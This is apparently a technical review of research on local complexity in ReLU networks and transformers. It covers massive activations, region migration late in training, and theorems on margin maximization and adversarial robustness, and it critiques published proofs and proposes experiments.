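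Results of embedding attacks are also hard to compare across checkpoints, because the embeddings are weights that can grow during training while ε and the radius for LC stay fixed. Suppose training doubled all the embeddings and the output of every block. The predictions of GPT and Pythia would not change, because both normalize the representation before each block and before the final layer. But a perturbation of 0.001 would be half as large relative to the embeddings, so adversarial accuracy would rise and LC would fall. The sum of the three largest activations would double. All three curves would move as they do in Pythia.

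Massive activations in Pythia are more than this kind of rescaling, because their ratio to the median also grows. But the ratio doesn't show how much of the gain in adversarial accuracy comes from larger embeddings. Setting ε and the LC radius to a fixed fraction of the typical embedding size at each checkpoint would remove this uncertainty. The image models don't have this problem because their pixel scale is fixed.

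### Removing the large activations

Fahradyan and colleagues tested for a causal effect by setting the largest activations in three trained transformers to zero and comparing the results with those from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. Removing the large activations lowered accuracy, so they measured adversarial consistency, the share of predictions that the attack leaves unchanged, whether or not they are correct.

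| Model | Change | Accuracy | Consistency | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | top 4 zeroed | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | random 4 zeroed | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | top 4 zeroed | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | random 4 zeroed | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
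| Pythia 160M | top 6 zeroed | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | random 6 zeroed | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

When the large activations were suppressed, LC rose in all three models and consistency fell. The effect was greatest in GPT, where LC almost quadrupled and the attack changed nearly every prediction. Pythia 160M had little robustness to lose, since the attack changed 93% of its predictions even without suppression.

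Consistency doesn't fully correct for falling accuracy. A damaged model tends to be less certain, and a small attack can flip a nearly tied prediction even if no neuron boundary is close. GPT lost more than half of its accuracy, so some of its loss of consistency may reflect smaller margins. Reporting the margins before and after suppression would help separate the two effects.

Randomly chosen activations are a weak control because most of them are small. Zeroing an activation of 2,622 moves the representation about 13,000 times as far as zeroing one of 0.2. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already found that zeroing a few median-sized activations in LLaMA2 did not reduce performance. A better control would move the representation just as far in a random direction, or zero enough ordinary activations to cause the same loss of accuracy.

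Zero is also an unnatural value for an activation that is normally in the thousands. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zeroing can take a model well outside its usual range of activations, and recommends using the activation's mean or its value on another input instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero an arbitrary choice. For massive activations, the choice of replacement value makes a large difference. The table gives the average accuracy of two LLaMA2 models on five question-answering tasks, as measured by Sun, Chen and colleagues.

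| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.95% | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 36.75% | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 68.94% | 71.92% |

Replacing each massive activation with its mean would be a cleaner test of how these activations affect robustness, because it should leave the model intact. It would remove the variation in their values but keep their size. If local complexity and consistency stayed the same, the constant part of the activations would be enough to maintain both, as the theory suggests. If consistency rose, the attack must have worked partly by changing the massive activations.

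The mean can't show what happens without large values, though. One could test this by shrinking them gradually and looking for a range in which accuracy holds but LC rises. Fahradyan and colleagues reduced the dominant activation in a residual MLP to 66%, 33% and 0% of its size, but they used these steps only to visualize the linear regions.

It is unclear what the large activations contribute that ordinary biases could not. In a network without normalization, a constant activation c adds w_k·c to a neuron's pre-activation, which has the same effect as adding w_k·c to its bias. In the worked example, the activation of 4 could be replaced by a bias change of +0.4 or −0.4, matching the sign of its contribution, and the boundary would stay at the same distance. Massive activations may therefore be one way for a network to create large effective biases, which could explain why plain networks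 also show region migration.

### Lower complexity and greater robustness need separate evidence

The evidence that large activations lower LC is fairly good in the networks tested. Besides the suppression results, Fahradyan and colleagues used SplineCam to examine the last layer of a residual MLP on a plane through three data points. Removing the dominant activation raised the number of regions from 3,083 to 4,558. The weights were unchanged, so the neuron boundaries in that layer's input space had not moved, but the representations had moved to where the boundaries were denser.

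The evidence that lower LC then makes these networks robust is much weaker, because zeroing an activation changes LC, slopes and margins at the same time. LC alone also doesn't predict how much robustness a model loses. It rose by about 30% in both ViT Tiny and Pythia 160M, but ViT Tiny lost 45% of its consistency and Pythia lost 85%. The models and tasks differ too much for this comparison to rule out a causal link.

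Other work links large activations to both robustness and vulnerability. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found outlier features in most of the image models that were robust to natural changes to ImageNet photographs, and none in the less robust models. It tested changes in the kind of photograph, not deliberate attacks. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that adversarial attacks on large vision transformers seem to exploit massive activations. Adding a few specially trained tokens to the input returned these activations to normal under attack in DINOv2 but seemed to increase them in OpenCLIP. A massive activation could keep a representation far from neuron boundaries and still give an attacker a single value whose change affects the whole network.

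Preventing massive activations in a trained model still causes the damage that zeroing them does. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that a single input value triggers these activations in a particular layer. Changing that value would be a more precise intervention, but it would still remove activations that the rest of the model depends on.

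A better test would be to train comparable models without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalization in their seven-billion-parameter models, which reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, and the models predicted text as well as before or slightly better. They did not measure LC or adversarial accuracy. If such models had higher LC but were just as robust as the baseline, massive activations would affect LC without being needed for robustness. If their LC also fell late in training, massive activations would not be needed for region migration in transformers either. If the models had higher LC and were less robust, that would support the proposed explanation. However, the change in normalization could affect both directly, so the result would need to hold for more than one type of normalization.

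## Why local complexity falls late in training

Large activations may explain how boundaries end up far from the data in some networks, but not why this takes so long. Humayun and colleagues give a partial explanation. A classifier's output should change quickly at the decision boundary and slowly elsewhere, so a piecewise linear function with a limited number of pieces works best with most of them there. The toy function g needs only two kinks, both next to its decision boundary, and a third kink anywhere else would serve no purpose.

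This argument compares finished functions, regardless of the order in which training finds them. Humayun and colleagues say it is unclear why region migration comes so late, or why boundaries first gather around the data and then move away.

### From the kernel regime to feature learning

Patel and Montúfar propose that training passes through two regimes. In the kernel regime, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the output is approximately a linear function of the weights. Many small weight changes can still add up to fit the training data, but each neuron responds to much the same inputs as before. In the feature-learning (or rich) regime, the weights move far enough for neurons to respond to new patterns. If boundaries hardly move in the kernel regime and rearrange in the rich regime, local complexity (LC) could fall long after the network has fitted its data.

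For two-layer networks, they prove that if the parameters move by at most ε in total, LC changes by at most C·ε for some constant C. Their proof ignores changes in the biases, so its value of C is too small, but the result holds with a larger one. For example, changing the neuron ReLU(2x − 2) to ReLU(2x − 2.1) moves its kink to 1.05 and raises the density at that point from about 2.2 to 16, while the published constant allows a change of only 0.8.

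The switch to the rich regime is not proved for these networks. Patel and Montúfar borrow the idea from Lyu and colleagues (2024), whose proof requires a smooth network, and call it "only a heuristic way" to view grokking in ReLU networks. As evidence of feature learning, they plot the weight vectors of a network with 5,000 hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 digits. The vectors form more intricate clusters after a million steps than at step 494, before LC dropped.

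This account fits the early part of training poorly. LC should stay nearly constant in the kernel regime, but in most of the 2024 runs it fell and then rose before its final fall. The boundaries clearly moved a lot early on, so the late fall can't simply be when they start to move.

### Lower-rank representations

Feature learning could lower LC by reducing the number of input directions to which the network responds. Patel and Montúfar measure this with the local rank (LR), which averages the rank of each layer's Jacobian over the data. The Jacobian's rows are the gradients of the layer's pre-activations with respect to the input, so its rank is the number of independent directions in which the pre-activations can move when the input changes slightly.

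Their Theorem 5 connects local rank to LC. The argument for an upper limit on LC has three steps.

1. LC is at most C_bias times the sum of all neurons' gradient norms, where C_bias is the highest value of the noise density (about 8 for σ = 0.05).
2. In a layer of n neurons, this sum is at most √n·‖J‖, where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
3. If J has rank r and stretches no direction by more than a factor s, then ‖J‖ ≤ s·√r.

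Together, these steps give

LC ≤ C_bias · s · Σ_l √(n_l·LR_l)

where the sum runs over the hidden layers. (The published formula has the number of inputs in place of √n_l because of a slip in the second step, but LC depends on the rank in the same way.) If the local rank of a layer falls from 100 to 4, that layer's term shrinks by a factor of five. The reduction disappears if the layer stretches the remaining directions five times as much.

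Theorem 5 also contains a converse, that low LC limits how many directions a layer can stretch by more than a chosen threshold. Like Theorem 7, it includes the correction ξ and is weakest after region migration.

In one experiment, Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network to predict two outputs from 100 normally distributed inputs. LC and local rank dropped sharply together late in training. Over six runs, the correlation between them was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. On MNIST, local rank changed in a more complicated way, but it dropped at about the time LC fell and robustness rose.

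The close correlation isn't strong evidence that lower rank causes lower LC, because both quantities depend on the same gradients. If training shrank every neuron's gradient, LC could fall and fewer directions would exceed the rank threshold without either change causing the other. The experiment is better evidence that a late fall in LC doesn't require a decision boundary, since it is a regression task with no classes. If the inputs and outputs are jointly normal, the best prediction is linear, so LC may have fallen because the network was approaching a function with no kinks.

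### Bounds from the size of the weights

Patel and Montúfar's other argument uses the representation cost R(f), the smallest parameter norm with which a network can compute the function f. Proposition 8 shows that LC is at most a constant times R(f)^L, where L is the number of layers. Training that favors small weights would then also favor low LC.

The proposition can't be correct as stated. Multiplying a network's output weights by 0.0001 makes its function 10,000 times smaller without changing its local complexity. Much smaller weights can compute this new function, so repeating the step brings R(f) arbitrarily close to zero and eventually below the minimum that the proposition allows.

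The proof does support a bound based on the network's actual parameter norm ‖θ‖. The Jacobian of layer l is a product of l weight matrices with the rows of switched-off neurons set to zero, so its norm is at most the product of their norms. In a network whose hidden layers all have n neurons, this leads to

LC ≤ C_bias · √n · Σ_l (‖θ‖²/l)^(l/2)

This bound is very loose. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 200 neurons and standard He initialization, it is about one million, while adding up the typical gradient norms directly gives a limit of about 7,000.

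Corollary 10 applies the same reasoning to weight decay. If the parameter norm settles at a multiple of (log 1/λ)^(1/L), where λ is the weight decay, then LC is at most a multiple of log(1/λ). Lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 would double this bound. Patel and Montúfar label the corollary informal because the assumption about the norm comes from Lyu and colleagues' work on smooth networks. In their runs, a straight-line fit to the bound accounted for about 70% of the variation in final LC.

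Proposition 9 uses a theorem by Timor and colleagues (2023) about networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights. In very deep networks of this kind, most weight matrices have low effective rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of their size. If a two-layer network whose weight matrices have norms of at most 20 can fit the data, the theorem limits the typical effective rank to about 35 in a four-layer network and about 4 in a 20-layer network. A random 200 × 200 matrix has an effective rank of about 50, so the theorem helps little with the four-layer digit classifiers.

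| Claim | Status | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| LC hardly changes while the parameters barely move | proved for two-layer networks | the published constant is too small |
| Low local rank limits LC (Theorem 5) | proved with a corrected constant | the remaining directions may stretch more |
| Low representation cost limits LC (Proposition 8) | wrong as stated, correct for the actual parameter norm | very loose |
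| The smallest-weight solution has limited LC (Proposition 9) | proved only at the global optimum, with constants taken from Proposition 8 | training may not reach the optimum |
| Weight decay limits LC (Corollary 10) | informal | gives no limit without weight decay |
| A late change of regime causes the fall in LC | heuristic | early LC is not constant |

### Region migration without weight decay

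Humayun and colleagues used no weight decay outside their MNIST runs, and local complexity still fell late in training. The limit in Corollary 10 goes to infinity as λ approaches zero, so weight decay can't be the general explanation.

A theorem that Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, take from earlier work describes what can happen instead. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Training uses the logistic or exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps, which is known as gradient flow. Once the network fits the training data, its parameter norm grows without limit. The direction of the parameter vector, however, approaches a stationary point of this problem:

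minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

N(xᵢ) is the network's output and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. Patel and Montúfar use this same margin-maximization problem, so training can approach it without weight decay. But the growing norm weakens their bound on local complexity during the same period that local complexity falls.

In a two-layer network, the sign-change count depends only on the direction of the parameters, so the count could fall late in training if that direction changes slowly.

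There is still no good explanation for why regions migrate late in training under Adam, which all the 2024 runs used. The gradient of the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes) shrinks as the margin m grows, which could slow everything that happens after fitting. If the margin grows at a rate of e^(−m), it takes about 150 times as long to reach 10 as to reach 5. But Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which removes much of this slowdown.

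### Proofs that training can end in fragile networks

Maximizing the margin here means keeping the parameters small, not keeping the inputs far from the decision boundary, so it need not make the network robust. Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with d mutually perpendicular inputs of length √d, half in each class. They compare two networks that each have one neuron per input and output exactly +1 or −1 on every training example. The table applies their formulas to d = 784.

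| | Network with biases | Network without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of squared parameters | 1,572 | 785 |
| Distance from an input to the other neurons' boundaries | 14 | 0 |
| Patel and Montúfar's density at an input (σ = 0.05) | practically 0 | 223 |
| ℓ2 change needed to flip the class | at least 14 | at most 2.8 |

The network without biases has smaller parameters and is better by the standard of margin maximization. But in this network every input lies on the boundaries of all 783 other neurons, so a small change can switch on many of them at once. The fragile network also has much higher local complexity than the network with biases, which supports the link between local complexity and robustness. It also undermines the argument from weight norms, because the fragile network has the smaller weights.

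Unlike the example, their Theorem 4.1 describes where training ends, for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. It assumes m training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular, with m at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them. If a fixed share of the inputs belongs to each class, every network at a stationary point of the margin problem has adversarial examples at an ℓ2 distance on the order of √(d/m). The same change, either added or subtracted, flips the network's prediction on every training example. Yet there is a network whose predictions on these examples flip only under changes on the order of √d.

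The proof also shows that, when the inputs are perpendicular and the output weights are ±1, every neuron that pushes the output toward the wrong class is either already on at a training input or switches on at a boundary within √(m/d) of it. That distance is at most about 0.58, while the inputs have length 28 if d = 784. So in this limit there is no wide zone around each input where opposing neurons stay off.

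Vardi and colleagues also tested larger datasets than the theorem covers, with up to d^1.5 random inputs and d between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the examples lay on or close to the margin. Moving these examples along a single direction, by a distance well below √d, flipped the network's classification of all of them. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

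### Clustered data and unseen examples

This theorem covers only training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new examples from k clusters. The cluster centers have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each cluster has a single label. With at least k·ln²(d) training examples and some mild conditions on the size of the dataset, networks at stationary points of the margin problem classify new examples accurately. But if both labels are common, a change on the order of √(d/k) flips the prediction for almost all new examples. A robust network again exists, with only one neuron per cluster.

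Suppose the data form k = 100 very tight clusters with perpendicular centers in d = 10,000 dimensions. A linear classifier that adds up all the centers, each with the sign of its label, has a margin of 1 at each center and a slope of √(k/d) = 0.1, so a change of length 10 can bring its output to zero. In the robust network, each neuron responds to one cluster and stays off near the others, so flipping the class takes a change of length at least 50. Frei and colleagues show that the networks found by training are nonlinear but still respond to all k directions, much as the linear classifier does.

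The robust network looks like the result of region migration. Its region boundaries lie between the clusters, where they protect each example from changes in directions that matter only for other clusters. The linear classifier has no such boundaries. Frei and colleagues also cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, training two-layer leaky ReLU networks on linearly separable data leads to a linear classifier. Training can therefore simplify a function without making it robust.

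The activation function also matters. Min and Vidal (2024) reply in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that gradient flow can produce accurate and robust two-layer networks on similar clustered data if a polynomial version of ReLU replaces the usual one. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose 100 perpendicular clusters share a label and all inputs have length 1. A neuron aimed at one cluster responds with 1 to that cluster and 0 to the others. A neuron aimed at their average responds with 0.1 to each, or 10 in total, so ordinary ReLU favors averaging. Cubing the responses reduces the averaging neuron's total to 0.1 but leaves the single-cluster neuron's total at 1, so the single-cluster neuron is favored. Their result shows that gradient training doesn't inherently prevent robustness, but it doesn't explain delayed robustness in networks with ordinary ReLU.

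### Directions that the data do not span

Training can also leave a network sensitive to directions in which the data never vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks with d inputs and m hidden neurons. Training changes only the first-layer weights, which start as random normal values with variance 1/d. The output weights are fixed at ±1/√m.

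The reason for the sensitivity is short. The gradient for a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of training inputs. If all inputs lie in a subspace of dimension k, gradient descent can never change the part of the weights perpendicular to it. At any input in the subspace, the output therefore keeps a random gradient in the perpendicular directions, with an average squared norm of

(share of neurons that are on) · (1 − k/d)

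With d = 784, k = 100 and half the neurons active, the gradient norm stays at about 0.66 however long training lasts. The total variation therefore can't fall below a fixed minimum, even if local complexity keeps falling.

Robustness can increase even when the gradient is constant, because the margin can keep growing. If the perpendicular gradient is 0.66 and the activation pattern stays the same, an attack in that direction needs a change of about 1.5 when the margin is 1 and about 30 when it is 20. Long training could make a network more robust in these directions without moving any boundary away from the data. Weight decay would also help by shrinking the perpendicular weights, since the loss doesn't maintain them.

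MNIST has directions that the data do not span, because the corner pixels are black in every image. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, these pixels are always 0, so the weights on them receive no gradient from the loss, even with Adam. Attacking only the corner pixels at each checkpoint would show how much of the late gain in robustness comes from these directions. Photographs rarely have such pixels, so this mechanism probably contributes less on CIFAR-10.

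### Whether the theories contradict each other

Patel and Montúfar's results and the proofs of fragility use the same margin problem, but they don't formally contradict each other. Proposition 9 limits the LC of networks with at least three layers at the global optimum. The theorems of Vardi et al. and Frei et al. are about the robustness of two-layer networks at every stationary point, which may not even be a local optimum. A classifier can also have low LC and still be fragile, as linear classifiers show.

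The data also differ from what the theorems assume. With 784 inputs, the theorem about training examples covers at most 261 images, even if they are exactly perpendicular, while the main MNIST run used 1,000. The theorem about clusters would require the average images of the ten digits to have cosine similarities below 0.01 with one another. Real digits overlap far more than this because pixel values are never negative and digits share many pixels.

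These proofs also use "non-robust" in a relative sense, to mean that when d is large, a network's smallest successful attack is much smaller than the best possible network would allow. In the example with 100 clusters, a network whose smallest successful attack grew from 1 to 10 late in training would become much more robust, but it would still be fragile compared with the network that withstands changes of up to 50.

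The theorems also describe a limit that ordinary training may never approach. To get close to it, Vardi and colleagues raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps and stopped only when the exponential loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which requires every margin to exceed 69. The 2024 runs may still have been far from this limit, even if they were late in training as judged by test accuracy.

However, the proofs do rule out the simple version of the explanation, in which margin maximization makes networks robust on any data. Training two-layer networks on Frei and colleagues' clustered data, while tracking LC and the size of the smallest successful attack, would help explain why the two lines of work disagree. If robustness rose and later declined, they would be describing different stages of training. If it never rose, delayed robustness would depend on the structure of the data.

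### Neural collapse and compression

Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, happens at about the same time as the late fall in local complexity. Once a classifier has fitted its training data, the last hidden layer's values for examples of the same class become more and more alike. Patel and Montúfar take this to imply that the network's function is flat around the data, which would be consistent with both low total variation and region migration. Humayun and colleagues mention a possible connection between neural collapse and the fall in local complexity but do not explore it.

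Collapse alone doesn't imply flatness, because it concerns the function's values only at the training examples. A function can have the same value at x = 0 and x = 1 and zigzag steeply in between. Collapse also concerns one layer, while LC adds up boundaries in all layers. And collapse can't explain the late fall in LC in the regression experiment, which has no classes. To test whether collapse drives region migration in classifiers, one could track the spread within each class along with the LC of each layer. If it does, the spread should shrink first, and the last layer should lose its nearby boundaries before the others.

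Compression is a more general explanation that also covers regression. According to this account, a network first fits its data and then discards information about the input that it doesn't need for the output. The two outputs in the regression experiment need at most two directions of the 100-dimensional input, so compression should lower the local rank late in training. Patel and Shwartz-Ziv studied the same example in 2024 in terms of information.

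Compression, though, is close to a restatement of the fall in LC. Theorem 5 ties LC to local rank, so calling the drop in rank "compression" doesn't identify what causes the drop or why it comes late. An experiment could test whether high rank keeps LC high by penalizing the rank of the hidden layers from the start of training. If LC then fell early, high-rank representations would have been keeping it high. If LC still rose and fell at the usual time, something else would have to be the cause.
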